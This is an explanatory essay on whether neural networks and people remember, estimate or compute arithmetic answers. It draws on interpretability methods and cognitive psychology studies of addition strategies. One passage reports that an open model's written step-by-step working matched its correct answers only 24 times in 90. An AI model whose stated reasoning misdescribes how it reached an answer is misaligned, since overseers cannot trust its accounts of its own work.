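# When a Neural Network Computes an Answer and When It Only Approximates One

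## What remembering, estimating and computing an answer mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and they pick up arithmetic along the way. A model asked for 27 + 64 will almost certainly answer 91, but nobody wrote down the steps it uses to get there. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explained in its 2025 post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that models learn their own strategies during training, and that its developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

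So a right answer doesn't show how the network got it. The network may have remembered 91, made an estimate that happened to be exactly right, or computed it. People also get 91 in each of these ways, and it is easier to start with them.

### Three ways to add 27 and 64

Someone who has memorized a table of two-digit sums can recall that 27 + 64 is 91 without adding the numbers. This is retrieval, in which the answer comes from a stored link between the problem and its answer. Psychologists have long compared it to looking up an answer in a printed table. *The effect of a Schema-based method on correcting persistent errors*, a 2024 study of mental arithmetic, lists "table-search models" as one of two kinds of theory about how people recall sums.

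A second person rounds 27 up to 30 and 64 down to 60, and says "about 90". This is estimation, which produces a value near the answer. People estimate when they lack the time or attention for an exact calculation, and also, as *Solving Math Problems Approximately* points out, as a "sanity check" on a result they already have. The rounding rule can vary. In the experiment in *Within-item strategy switching in arithmetic*, children had to round both numbers down or both up, without correcting the result afterwards. Those rules would give 80 or 100 for 27 + 64.

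The third person adds 27 and 64 by columns. They add 7 + 4 = 11, write 1 and carry 1, then add 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 and write 9 in the tens column, which gives 91. The carry is the 1 that passes to the next column when a column's digits sum to ten or more. Column addition is an algorithm, or procedure: a fixed set of steps that gives the right answer for every input in a stated range, here all pairs of whole numbers. *Spatial grounding of symbolic arithmetic* (Blini, Pitteri and Zorzi, 2018) describes two other procedures, which people use to add two-digit numbers in their heads. In the "base-ten" procedure, a person adds the tens (20 + 60 = 80), adds the ones (7 + 4 = 11) and combines the results. In the "sequential" procedure, a person counts up in tens from the first number (37, 47 and so on to 87) and then adds the 4.

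On 27 + 64 there is little to choose between the three people. Other sums separate them, and so does a mistake in the working:

| Sum | Table of two-digit sums | Rounding to the nearest ten | Columns | Columns, carry forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 81 |
| 34 + 54 | 88 | 80 | 88 | 88 |
| 25 + 45 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| 127 + 64 | no entry | 190 | 191 | 181 |

The table gives the exact answer to every sum it contains, but no answer when the numbers are too large for it. A misprint would make one sum wrong and leave the neighbouring ones correct. Rounding always gives an answer, with an error of up to ten that depends on how far the numbers are from a multiple of ten. Forgetting to carry from the ones to the tens makes the answer exactly ten too low. It doesn't affect sums like 34 + 54, where there is nothing to carry, so a teacher who set only such sums would never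 find the mistake.

### Exact and general are different things

In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the prevailing question about language models and arithmetic as whether the models "truly compute" or only match patterns, and they argue for patterns. This question conflates two contrasts, one between exact and approximate output and the other between a general procedure and a method that works only for some inputs.

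A lookup table, meaning a list that stores one answer for each input and has no steps in common between inputs, is exact without being a procedure. It is also expensive. A table for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries, a table up to 999 needs a million, and every further digit multiplies the size by a hundred. Column addition gets by on the hundred sums of two single digits plus a rule for carrying, and with those it covers numbers of any length. (Those hundred sums are themselves a small table, which most adults know by heart, so even the model case of working something out has some remembering in it.)

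Rounding is the reverse case, because its output is approximate but its method is general. The steps are the same for every pair of numbers, and the error never exceeds ten. Someone might instead notice that a number in the twenties plus a number in the sixties makes "about 90". The true sums run from 80 to 98, so the error again never exceeds ten, but the rule is useless outside those two ranges. It is a heuristic, a simple rule that narrows down or favours some answers and is right only for some inputs. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), some researchers report finding heuristics in language models.

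Someone can have the right procedure and still carry it out badly. *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn's 1980 account of children's mistakes in subtraction, drew on thousands of students' tests and separated two kinds of error. A slip is something the student did not intend to do. A "bug" is a faulty version of the procedure that the student follows consistently, such as borrowing from the next column whether or not the problem calls for it. Anyone who knows a child's bug can predict which problems the child will get wrong and which wrong digits they will write. A tired adult who drops one carry in an addition problem has made a slip but still has the right procedure, while a child who never carries has a bug, even though the child gets 34 + 54 right every time. Wrong answers alone are therefore poor evidence that someone is guessing, and the same caution should probably apply to networks.

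### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or numbers. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) examines two models that have a separate token for every whole number up to 520, so 27, 64 and 91 are one token each, while larger numbers may take several.

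For each token, the model starts a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the stream to an "information highway". Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from one token position to another. Without it, no information about the 27 could reach the position where the answer has to appear. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple function to the total (in the original design, one that turns negative totals into zero), and adds the result, weighted again, back into the stream.

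Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, write a layer in two lines. Leaving aside some rescaling, with h for the stream as it enters the layer:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The layer passes h″ on to the next one. Because each part only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the parts have added so far. Researchers can therefore measure what any one part contributed.

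After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary (*WASD*, 2026). One run from input to next output token is called a forward pass. The model then adds the chosen token to the input and runs another pass, so it produces the answer from left to right.

Writing the answer from left to right makes addition awkward, because carries move from right to left. A model that writes 91 one digit at a time produces the 9 before the 1, so its first forward pass must already account for the carry from 7 + 4. Each pass also has the same number of layers whether the model is adding 2 + 2 or two thirty-digit numbers. The model can get more steps only by writing out its working, since every extra token adds another pass.

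Baeumel and colleagues followed sums such as 306 + 136 through GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022 with 44 layers. After each part of each layer, they converted the residual stream into a token, as if the model had to answer at that point. Attention brought the numbers of the problem to the final position in the middle layers, and the MLPs seemed to combine them. On the larger sums, tokens of roughly the right size appeared around layer 28. The correct answer began to rise in the ranking at about layer 35 and typically ranked first only in the last layer. This order closely resembles an estimate followed by an exact calculation, but it does not show that the model built the exact answer from the estimate.

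Researchers often train a probe, a simple function that reads some quantity from a network's internal activity, such as whether a sum needs a carry. If the probe works on new sums, and a comparison with random labels rules out a fluke, the information is present in the activity. But Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may ignore what a probe can read, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

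Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part of its activity. Researchers remove that part, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value, or replace it with activity from a different input (an interchange intervention). They then see what the network can no longer do. If it fails on sums with carries but still gets other sums right, the missing part probably mattered for carrying. If nothing changes, the network may not use that part, or another part may have made up for its loss.

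### Why the method matters when the answer is right

A computer can quickly test a network on all 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, and if every sum is right, it makes no practical difference whether the network remembers or calculates. The difference matters for inputs that haven't been tested. There are roughly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and nobody will ever check more than a tiny fraction of them. Barez and colleagues note that two models can give identical answers on every tested input while one relies on a method that carries over to new inputs and the other on a shortcut that fails.

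In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke gave a famous example of this problem. He invented an operation, quus, which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. A person who has only ever added numbers below 57 has given answers that fit plus and quus equally well. The two operations differ on 27 + 64, where plus gives 91 and quus gives 5. Kripke's question was broader than prediction, since he wanted to know what makes it true that a person means plus at all. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies his argument to language models and concludes that success on a finite test does not establish that a model has acquired the rule. A less contrived example than quus is column addition without carrying, which a test full of sums like 34 + 54 could not distinguish from correct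 addition because those sums need no carrying.

A model's written steps do not necessarily show how it reached its answer. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, an explicit rule for adding digit by digit and had it write out every step. It got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but the written steps followed the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. For the other 66, the model either reached the sum by some route other than the steps it wrote or followed the rule but wrote the steps down incorrectly, and the score is the same in both cases.

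He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, agree that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, so they look at a learner's method to determine which rule it has learned. They compare two learners that repeat a string of symbols backwards. The first stores each symbol under its position in the string. If its training stopped at 40 symbols, it has learned nothing about position 41. The second moves a counter up one step for each symbol it reads and down one step for each symbol it outputs. Before each step down, it looks up the symbol it read when the counter last had its current value. It uses the value only to find this match, so a string of 500 symbols presents no kind of situation that strings of one or two symbols didn't already contain. Both learners would get full marks on short strings, and only someone who knew how they worked could predict which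 would fail on a long one.

Whether anyone can do the same for a real network depends partly on what counts as computing a sum, and there are three main views. On the first, a network computes sums only if its method gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, like the child in Wei (2026), *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, who learns the rule and can then add numbers of any length. On the second, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a network carries out an algorithm if its internal states, and the causal links between them, correspond to the algorithm's variables and steps. On the third, computing is a matter of degree and can be mixed with remembering and estimating, so a single network may remember one part of an answer while it estimates or works out another. The best-known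 example is Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

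## How children and adults choose between remembering and working out

People rarely use only one method to add. Within a few minutes, a six-year-old may recall the answer to 2 + 2, solve 6 + 3 by counting up from 6, and solve 4 + 3 by counting from one. Psychologists have timed people on sums like these since the 1960s. For a long time, most of them assumed that children of a given age all used the same method. They found that this was wrong only after they changed how they collected their data.

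### Counting on from the larger number

*An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems* (Groen, 1967) describes five ways of adding by counting, each written as a short computer program. Each program has a counter that it can set to a number or raise by one. For 2 + 6, a child could set the counter to zero and count eight steps, or set it to 2 and count six more. The quickest way is to set it to 6 and count two more. Psychologists call this the min strategy because the number of steps is the minimum of the two numbers.

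All five programs always give the right answer, so accuracy can't tell them apart, but time can. If setting the counter takes a seconds and each count takes b seconds, then a sum that needs x counts takes

t = a + bx

With the min strategy, x is the smaller number. So 2 + 3 and 2 + 6 should take equally long, and 3 + 6 should take b seconds longer than either.

Groen gave 37 first-graders all 55 sums with totals up to nine, on five successive days, and timed how long they took to press a button with the answer. The min strategy best fitted the times of 20 children. One child's times fitted counting everything from zero, and the other 16 children's times fitted none of the programs well. Among the 20, each count added about 0.34 seconds, but doubles such as 3 + 3 were much faster than the min strategy predicted. Groen supposed that the children had memorized them. When he treated doubles as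 needing no counting, the min strategy explained 76% of the variation in average times, up from 57%, and the estimated time per count rose to 0.41 seconds. The best description in this early study was therefore a mixture of memory for the doubles and counting for most other sums.

Later work on groups of children kept finding that times rose with the smaller number. According to Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, psychologists accepted for 15 years that first- and second-graders add by the min strategy. In a 1987 study, Siegler timed young children as usual but also asked them how they had solved each sum. When he pooled all the answers, the times rose in a straight line with the smaller number, as before. Yet the children reported using the min strategy on only 36% of the sums. They described five approaches between them, and most used at least three.

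The times supported the children's reports. The smaller number explained 86% of the variation in time on sums where they reported the min strategy, but never as much as 40% where they reported anything else.

The children counted on from the larger number barely a third of the time, yet their average times closely matched that method, probably because the mix of methods changes with the size of the numbers. Children mostly recall the answer when both numbers are small, which is fast, and mostly count from one when both are large, which is slow. Average times therefore rise with the smaller number even if nobody counts on from the larger one. A formula can fit a group's times very well even when few of its members use the process it describes.

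### When a remembered answer is good enough

The best-known account of how children choose a method for a given sum is a model that Siegler and Jeff Shrager published in 1984. *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) describes it. In the model, a child associates each problem with several answers, right and wrong, with different strengths. For 5 + 3, the child may have links to 6, 7 and 9 as well as to 8. When the problem comes up, one of these answers comes to mind, with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. The child says it only if its strength is above a threshold, called the confidence criterion. Otherwise the child searches memory again, and after a set number of failed searches, counts instead.

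Take an invented example. The strengths for 2 + 1 add up to 1, and the right answer, 3, has 0.8 of that. The criterion is 0.5 and the child allows two searches. Each search brings up 3 with probability 0.8, and every other answer is too weak to say aloud. The child fails twice in a row with probability 0.2 × 0.2, so the probability of stating 3 from memory is

1 − 0.2² = 0.96

and the child counts in the remaining 4% of cases. Now suppose that for 3 + 5 the right answer has a strength of 0.3 and no other answer has more. Nothing can pass the criterion, so the child always counts, even though 8 comes to mind in three searches out of ten. Siegler calls the first distribution peaked and the second flat.

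The criterion affects what a child does as much as memory does. If the child in the example had a criterion of 0.9, they would count 2 + 1 every time, despite a strong link to the right answer. With a criterion of 0.1, and a strength of 0.15 on the wrong answer 4, they would hardly ever count but would say "4" about 16% of the time. A teacher would probably conclude that these children knew different things, although they differ only in how cautious they are.

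In the model, each answer a child gives strengthens the link between the problem and that answer, whether the answer is right or wrong and whether the child remembered it or counted. Suppose every answer adds 0.04. A child who counts 3 + 5 correctly six times raises the strength of 8 from 0.3 to 0.54, just above the criterion of 0.5. The total strength is now 1.24, so a single search brings up 8 with probability 0.54/1.24, or about 0.44, and at least one of two searches succeeds with probability of about 0.68. After counting all six times, the child will probably remember the answer on the seventh, a sudden change in behaviour produced by small, equal increases in strength.

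Accurate counting therefore builds the peaked distributions that make counting unnecessary. Counting mistakes can also carry over into memory. Siegler's example is 8 × 4, which children at first solve by adding fours. They sometimes add seven or nine fours and get 28 or 36, or add eight fours slightly wrong and get 33. Children make these same kinds of error most often when they retrieve products from memory, and adults make them under time pressure. So someone who answers 28 may have just added too few fours, or may be remembering an answer they got that way years ago, which complicates any attempt to infer a person's method from their errors.

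By 1988 Siegler had extended the computer simulation of the model to also keep a record of how fast and accurate each method had been, both on the particular problem and in general. The better a method's record, the more likely the simulation was to pick it. Kindergarteners and first-graders use the min strategy much more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, where they more often count from one. On 9 + 1 the min strategy needs a tenth as many counts as counting from one, but on 5 + 5 it needs half as many, and young children find each count harder when they start from a number like 5. The simulation came to show the same preference using only its records, without any component that reasoned about which method was better.

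### New methods alongside old ones

The 1988 simulation could select among methods but couldn't create new ones. To see how children discover new methods, Siegler and his student Eric Jenkins found nine children aged four and five who showed no sign of knowing the min strategy, and gave them seven sums a day for about 30 sessions. They videotaped the children and asked them after each sum how they had solved it. Seven of the nine discovered the strategy, some within the first five sessions and others only after the 25th. Some knew they had found something new and quicker, but others didn't realize it and even said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

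Siegler and Jenkins introduced sums such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23, which are tedious to count from one. Within two sessions, children went from using the min strategy (counting up from the larger number) on 15% of the sums they solved by counting to using it on 65%. Their use of it stayed high when they went back to ordinary sums like 7 + 4.

In *SCADS*, Shrager and Siegler (1998) describe a simulation that makes discoveries of this kind, the Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation, and list eight ways in which it behaves like children. For instance, it finds the same methods in the same order, and it applies a new method narrowly at first, then more widely after it meets challenging problems. It also makes discoveries without trial and error and without having failed first. This match is important because children seldom try faulty methods on the way to good ones, as a learner that made random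 changes and kept whatever worked would have to. Jones and VanLehn likewise found that their model of the shift to the min strategy had to do some of its learning without getting stuck first. The simulation shows that a fairly simple mechanism is enough to produce the eight patterns, but it is weaker evidence that children have that mechanism, since a different program might produce them too.

Children keep using old methods for years after they learn new ones. Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018), in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, gave subtraction problems such as 34 − 18 to Italian third- and fifth-graders, about 160 children in each of two experiments. In the first, the children described their method in their own words, and in the second they picked it from a list. Third-graders counted more and relied more on the column method they had learned for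 written work. Fifth-graders more often remembered the answer or split the numbers into convenient parts. But both age groups used every method. Psychologists call this pattern "overlapping waves", in which each method becomes more or less common with age but none replaces another at any one point.

### Adults have not stopped calculating

Educated adults mostly answer sums as easy as 5 + 3 from memory, but less consistently than one might think, given that they have met these sums thousands of times. LeFevre and colleagues reported in 1996 that adults said they retrieved the answer for more than 80% of sums with totals up to ten, but for only 47% of the larger one-digit sums, leaving out doubles. According to Metcalfe's *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults* (2010), Canadian university students solve up to 40% of basic additions by some procedure, such as working out 5 +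 3 as 5 + 1 + 1 + 1.

Adults' choices also depend on factors unrelated to the arithmetic, such as how a sum is written. They report far more counting and similar procedures for "six + seven" than for 6 + 7. Metcalfe suspected that number words look unfamiliar in a sum and so discourage people from trying to remember the answer. He had participants practise some sums in words, such as "three + four" and "six + nine", and then tested them on new combinations of the same words, such as "four + six". They reported remembering the answers to these new sums more often after the practice. Presumably they already had the answer to 4 + 6 stored, and they had become readier to use it.

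People also differ in how willing they are to rely on memory. *Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* (2006) describes two experiments in which undergraduates sometimes chose their own method and sometimes had to answer from memory. Comparing the two conditions shows how much people can remember and how often they choose to rely on it. Good retrievers used memory for almost everything. Not-so-good retrievers recalled fewer correct answers in both conditions. Perfectionists could retrieve the answers when they had to, but did so substantially less often when given a choice, like the child in the earlier example whose criterion was 0.9. An observer who saw only their free choices would underestimate how much they had memorized.

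### Remembering 3 + 2, or counting it very fast

All the adult figures so far come from people's own reports of what they did. Since 2012, a group of researchers in Switzerland and France has argued that these reports are wrong for the smallest sums, where people think they remember the answer but are counting too fast to notice.

In 1972 Groen and John Parkman found that each extra unit in the smaller number added 410 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to first-graders' answer times, but only 20 milliseconds to adults'. They thought 20 milliseconds was too fast for counting, and suggested that adults nearly always remember the answer and fall back on slow counting in about 5% of cases. That would account for the adults' figure, since 5% of 410 is about 20, but other explanations could also produce such a small increase.

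Uittenhove and colleagues tested 90 students at the University of Geneva on all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, six times each. A week later the students did every sum once more and said how they had solved it. For the main analysis the researchers kept the 51 students who said they retrieved practically all the small sums, and measured how much the answer time grew as the total went up by one:

| Type of sum | Example | Extra time per unit of the total |
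|---|---|---|
| Two different numbers, both from 1 to 4 | 3 + 2 | 47 ms |
| Doubles up to 5 + 5 | 4 + 4 | 8 ms |
| 1 plus a number from 5 to 9 | 7 + 1 | 7 ms |
| Other sums with totals from 7 to 10 | 2 + 6 | −5 ms (not reliably different from zero) |

The size of the numbers affected response times most for small sums like 3 + 2, where raising either number by one added about 45 milliseconds. This is hard to explain if all the answers come from memory, because children learn these sums first and practise them most, so the links should be strongest and size should matter least. Uittenhove and colleagues therefore proposed an automatic procedure that moves along the number sequence. For 3 + 2, it moves three steps, then two more, and arrives at 5. They suggest it works only for numbers up to 4 because people can hold about four items in the focus of attention at once. People are aware only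 of the result, so they report having remembered it.

Differences in working memory also support the idea that students work out very small sums step by step. If each step draws on working memory, the capacity to keep things in mind while using them, people with less of it should fall further behind with every step. On the very small sums, the third of students with the lowest working-memory scores took an extra 70 milliseconds per unit, compared with 29 for the third with the highest scores. There was no reliable difference on doubles.

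Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, reanalysed these results and rejected the conclusion. Their simplest objection is that sums with the same total should take the same number of steps, but the frequent retrievers answered 1 + 4 and 4 + 1 about 48 milliseconds faster than 2 + 3 and 3 + 2. Counting on from the larger number would explain that gap, since 1 + 4 needs one step and 2 + 3 needs two. But 4 + 1 took longer than 2 + 1, which also needs one step, so neither way of counting fits all twelve sums.

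Chen and Campbell also dispute that anything special happens at 4. Leaving out sums with a 1, they found that times rose in an almost perfectly straight line from totals of 5 to totals of 8, a range that includes 2 + 6 and 3 + 5. The line breaks only at totals of 9 and 10, and they think sums that make ten are unusually easy to remember. They also object that the students described their methods only after six rounds of practice, by which time they might have been remembering sums they had worked out in the first round. A few slow calculations among the early trials would be enough to make times rise with size. Consistent with this, the frequent retrievers were slower on the very small sums (821 milliseconds on average) than Canadian students in Campbell's earlier experiments (729), whose data still included any slow calculations.

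Perhaps the most serious problem for the counting account is that a model without counting produces similar times. In Campbell's 1995 network interference model, a problem activates many stored sums at once, and they inhibit one another until one dominates. This takes longer for larger totals because they are harder to tell apart. Chen and Campbell ran the model on the twelve very small sums, and its times correlated with the students' at 0.96. The total alone, which the counting account uses to predict times, correlated with them at 0.95. However, the model did not reproduce the advantage of sums with a 1, which Chen and Campbell also use as evidence against counting.

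Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) reply in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?* that the boundary at 4 disappears only if one ignores the totals of 9 and 10. They see no sign in the Geneva data that sums to ten are special, since students answered them no faster than sums to nine. They also point out that the interference model predicts a size effect for the other small sums, but the students showed none. The slope there was 1 millisecond even without the sums to ten. This objection is fair, and it leaves each side with a theory that fits part of the pattern. The reply does not address the late self-reports or the gap between 1 + 4 and 2 + 3.

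So 39,760 answer times have not settled how students add 3 and 2. Accuracy can't settle it either, because the students got only 0.7% of the small sums wrong and both theories predict nearly perfect scores. Self-report doesn't help because the dispute is about whether people can tell fast counting from remembering. People can misdescribe even what they do out loud, as did the children who claimed to count from one while counting on from the larger number. In 2007, Catherine Thevenot and two colleagues tried to avoid self-report by testing how well people remembered the numbers in a sum after answering it, reasoning that a long calculation would weaken their memory of them. Metcalfe found that disruption from switching between adding and a memory task contaminated this measure, and that it failed to detect at least one factor already known to affect people's choice of method.

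Another proposed sign of a procedure also proved unreliable. Michel Fayol and Thevenot reported in 2012 that showing the plus sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers sped up addition, but showing the multiplication sign early did not speed up multiplication, which suggested that the plus sign started a procedure. Chen and Campbell tested 144 Chinese and Canadian adults and found that showing the sign early sped up both operations, even for addition doubles, which both camps believe people retrieve from memory.

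The more promising evidence comes from testing whether practising one sum speeds up others. Practising a procedure should make people faster wherever it applies, while strengthening a memory should make them faster only on the sum they practised. Campbell and Chen, in *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition*, explain the test with letters. People solve B + 3 by counting C, D, E, which also gives them practice at B + 2, so they then answer B + 2 faster. If adults count 4 + 3 in the same way, practising it should speed up 4 + 2 and 4 + 1. In three experiments with 108 people, it did not. Earlier experiments had also found no transfer between other small sums, but practising 3 + 0 did speed up 8 + 0, where people apply a rule, so the test can detect a procedure. People also got faster at the sums with a 1 when those same sums were repeated, so there was room to improve.

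This evidence favours memory, at least for the mostly Canadian students who took part, and it doesn't rely on people's accounts of their own thinking. In *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, Baroody still thinks the case for recall is not clear-cut. He had argued since the 1980s that practice makes procedures automatic instead of replacing them with stored facts, and a procedure that had become specific to each sum might not transfer to other sums either. But such a procedure would be hard to distinguish from a memory by any behavioural test, and it would have lost the main advantage of a procedure, which is that it also works on unpractised sums.

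## How exact calculation is told apart from estimation in people

Fast counting is hard to tell from remembering because both give the exact answer. Estimation should be easier to recognise because estimates are usually a little off, although people also make mistakes when they calculate, and some guesses are right. The best evidence that exact calculation and estimation are different abilities comes from people who have lost one and kept the other.

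### Patients who lost part of their arithmetic

In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described NAU, a man with extensive damage to the left half of his brain. According to Dehaene (2002), NAU could not tell whether 2 + 2 was 3, 4 or 5, but he knew it was smaller than 9. Discover's *A Head for Numbers* notes that his injury was too large to reveal much about where this surviving sense of size lies in the brain.

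In 1982, Elizabeth Warrington had described a related case, a doctor known as DRC who still understood what adding and subtracting were and how to do them, but could no longer reliably recall simple facts such as 5 + 7. McCloskey, Caramazza and Basili (1985), in *Cognitive Mechanisms in Number Processing and Calculation*, explain how this can happen. Their model separates stored facts from procedures such as column addition. When adding 27 + 64, someone who had lost only the facts would know to start with the 7 and the 4, but would have to count to get 11. Someone who had lost only the procedure would know that 7 + 4 is 11, but might write down both digits instead of carrying the 1 and end up with 811.

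Like NAU, DRC could still give approximate answers despite his trouble with exact ones. Two such cases don't prove much about whether exact calculation and estimation use separate systems, because estimation may just be easier. A single damaged system could still be good enough to distinguish 4 from 9 but not 4 from 5. To rule this out, researchers need a patient who estimates poorly but can still calculate exactly.

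*Approximate quantities and exact number words* (Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues, 2003) compared two women who came close to this. BRI had a dementia that affected her language. She got 42 of 54 one-digit multiplications wrong (78%) but only 9 of 54 subtractions (17%), while 31 healthy people got about 4% and 2% wrong. Most of her wrong products were the answer to the matching addition, such as "nine" for 4 × 5. Her estimates and her judgements about sets of dots were normal. LEC had damage from a bleed in the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. She found subtraction harder than multiplication and was extremely slow at approximating. She also had trouble comparing two numbers and recognising at a glance how many dots were in a small set.

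Lemer and colleagues explain the contrast by supposing that people learn multiplication by rote, as strings of words, but solve subtractions by manipulating quantities. BRI's injury affected the words and LEC's the quantities. Together, the two cases make it unlikely that estimation is just an easier version of exact arithmetic. However, LEC was slow at approximating rather than unable to do it, and both women had other serious impairments. And if multiplication depends on a memorized table, BRI mainly lost that table, so her case is better evidence that estimating is separate from remembering an answer than that it is separate from working one out.

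A patient can also calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer. McCloskey and colleagues discuss a man, first described in 1969, who, when shown 4 + 5, said "eight", wrote "5", and picked 9 from a list. He consistently chose the right answer from a list but was nearly always wrong when he had to say or write it. His difficulty was in producing numbers, and an examiner who only listened to him would have concluded that he couldn't add.

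### Learning sums in two languages

Exact and approximate arithmetic also differ in healthy people. Spelke and Tsivkin (2001), in *Language and number*, reasoned that if people store exact answers partly as words, a sum learned in Russian should be harder to answer in English. A rough sense of quantity shouldn't depend on the language.

In one experiment, eight Russian–English bilingual students practised exact additions and estimates of cube roots and logarithms. Every problem appeared in words with two possible answers, such as 102 and 92 for "fifty-four and forty-eight". After two training sessions in each language, the students answered old and new problems in both. They were slower on exact sums in the language they had not practised them in. This held even for sums learned in English, although the students had grown up doing arithmetic in Russian. The language made no difference on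 the estimates.

Cube roots differ from sums in several ways, so Spelke and Tsivkin gave everyone the same additions in a second experiment. Four new students learned the exact sums, and another four learned to choose the nearest multiple of ten over a number 30 away from it. As before, exact sums were slower in the other language, and new exact sums were slower than practised ones, but neither change slowed the estimates. Accuracy on the additions stayed high throughout, so "poor transfer" here means that students took longer to answer.

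Spelke and Tsivkin conclude that people represent an approximate number as a "blur" on the number line. A blur around 100 overlaps with the blurs around nearby numbers, so practice with one sum also helps with sums close to it. They considered whether the students had instead memorized the exact answers but estimated afresh each time, and rejected this because the estimating group improved with practice at least as much as the exact group. That improvement isn't decisive evidence, since people who got quicker at estimating would also improve, and would be equally quick with new problems and in either language.

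On that reading, the estimators had a general method, while the exact group had memorised answers through practice. The exact group could also solve sums they had never practised, so they must have had a procedure too, but training improved it less than it improved their memory of particular sums. Transfer therefore shows whether what someone has learned is general, not whether it is exact.

The experiments are limited even for their original purpose. Each group had only four people, and the contrast did not appear for multiplication, where students were slower in the untrained language whether the answer was exact or approximate. Spelke and Tsivkin suggest that people have no way to multiply large quantities without words, but error rates on approximate multiplication were high, and they draw no strong conclusion.

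### Whether approximate sums are arithmetic at all

Long before children learn column addition, they can watch two groups of objects disappear behind a screen and estimate the total. Psychologists attribute this to an approximate number system, which represents quantities without words or digits and is present in infancy. In *Is Nonsymbolic Arithmetic Truly "Arithmetic"?*, Cheng and Kibbe (2023) asked whether this system's operations count as arithmetic.

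In ordinary arithmetic, 8 + 7 gives 15, which a person can then use in any other calculation. A child watching buttons pile up might do something simpler and keep one running impression of the quantity, which grows as more buttons appear. That would be enough to judge the total, but it would not give the child a separate result to use in another problem.

Cheng and Kibbe showed children two cartoon animals, each with a cup containing a hidden number of buttons. Gator's cup turned 9 buttons into 29, so it held 20. Cheetah's cup turned 9 into 17, so it held 8. Each set was visible for only three or four seconds, which made counting very difficult. The children then saw two unequal piles, for instance 5 and 13 buttons, and had to say whose cup would make the piles about the same. Of 74 children aged four to eight, 53 (72%) chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

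But they could have used a shortcut. Cheetah's cup had produced a pile of 17 and Gator's a pile of 29. Since 17 is closer to 13, a child could pick Cheetah without any idea of how many buttons were in the cup. In a second experiment, Cheng and Kibbe removed the shortcut by having both piles end at 30 buttons, with Gator's starting at 10 and Cheetah's at 22. Only 31 of 52 seven- and eight-year-olds (60%) chose correctly, which is not reliably better than guessing. The same children correctly compared the hidden quantities with visible piles 78% of the time, and they could usually balance two piles when they could see the available buttons. They seemed to know roughly how many buttons each cup held but to have trouble using that number in a new problem.

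The 60% result is weak evidence that the children lacked the ability. Each child answered the crucial question once, and the result is only about 1.3 times as likely if the children were guessing as if they were not. The comparison between the experiments is stronger evidence, because 20 of 24 children of the same age succeeded when the shortcut was available, on a task that required about as much memory. Cheng and Kibbe leave open whether adults, or children with some training, could do better.

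Children do seem able to reuse results when the quantities are small enough to keep track of exactly. Cheng and Kibbe, in *What Kinds of Computations Can Young Children Perform Over Non-Symbolic Representations* (2025), gave 99 children similar problems with sums like 1 + 2. Many struggled to work out what a cup had added, but those who worked it out could use the answer to balance two new piles. This suggests a stricter standard for calculating than getting close to the right answer. Under that standard, one step must produce a result that another step can use, as happens with every carry in column addition.

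### Rejecting an answer without working it out

People can often check an answer without calculating it. An odd number plus an even number is always odd, so 27 + 64 can't be 90. Krueger and Hallford reported in 1984 that adults reject a false sum faster when it breaks this odd–even rule. Ashcraft and Battaglia found in 1978 that adults also reject an answer faster when it is far from the true one. In both cases people save time by noticing that the answer is wrong before they finish the sum, if they do the sum at all.

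Such checks are heuristics, and they rule out many more wrong answers when combined. In 27 + 64, a number in the twenties plus a number in the sixties must come to between 80 and 98, which leaves 19 possible answers. An odd number plus an even number is odd, so only nine of these remain. Since 7 + 4 is 11, the answer must end in 1, which leaves 81 and 91. Someone who made all three checks would reject almost any wrong answer, but would accept 81, which a pupil gets by forgetting to carry.

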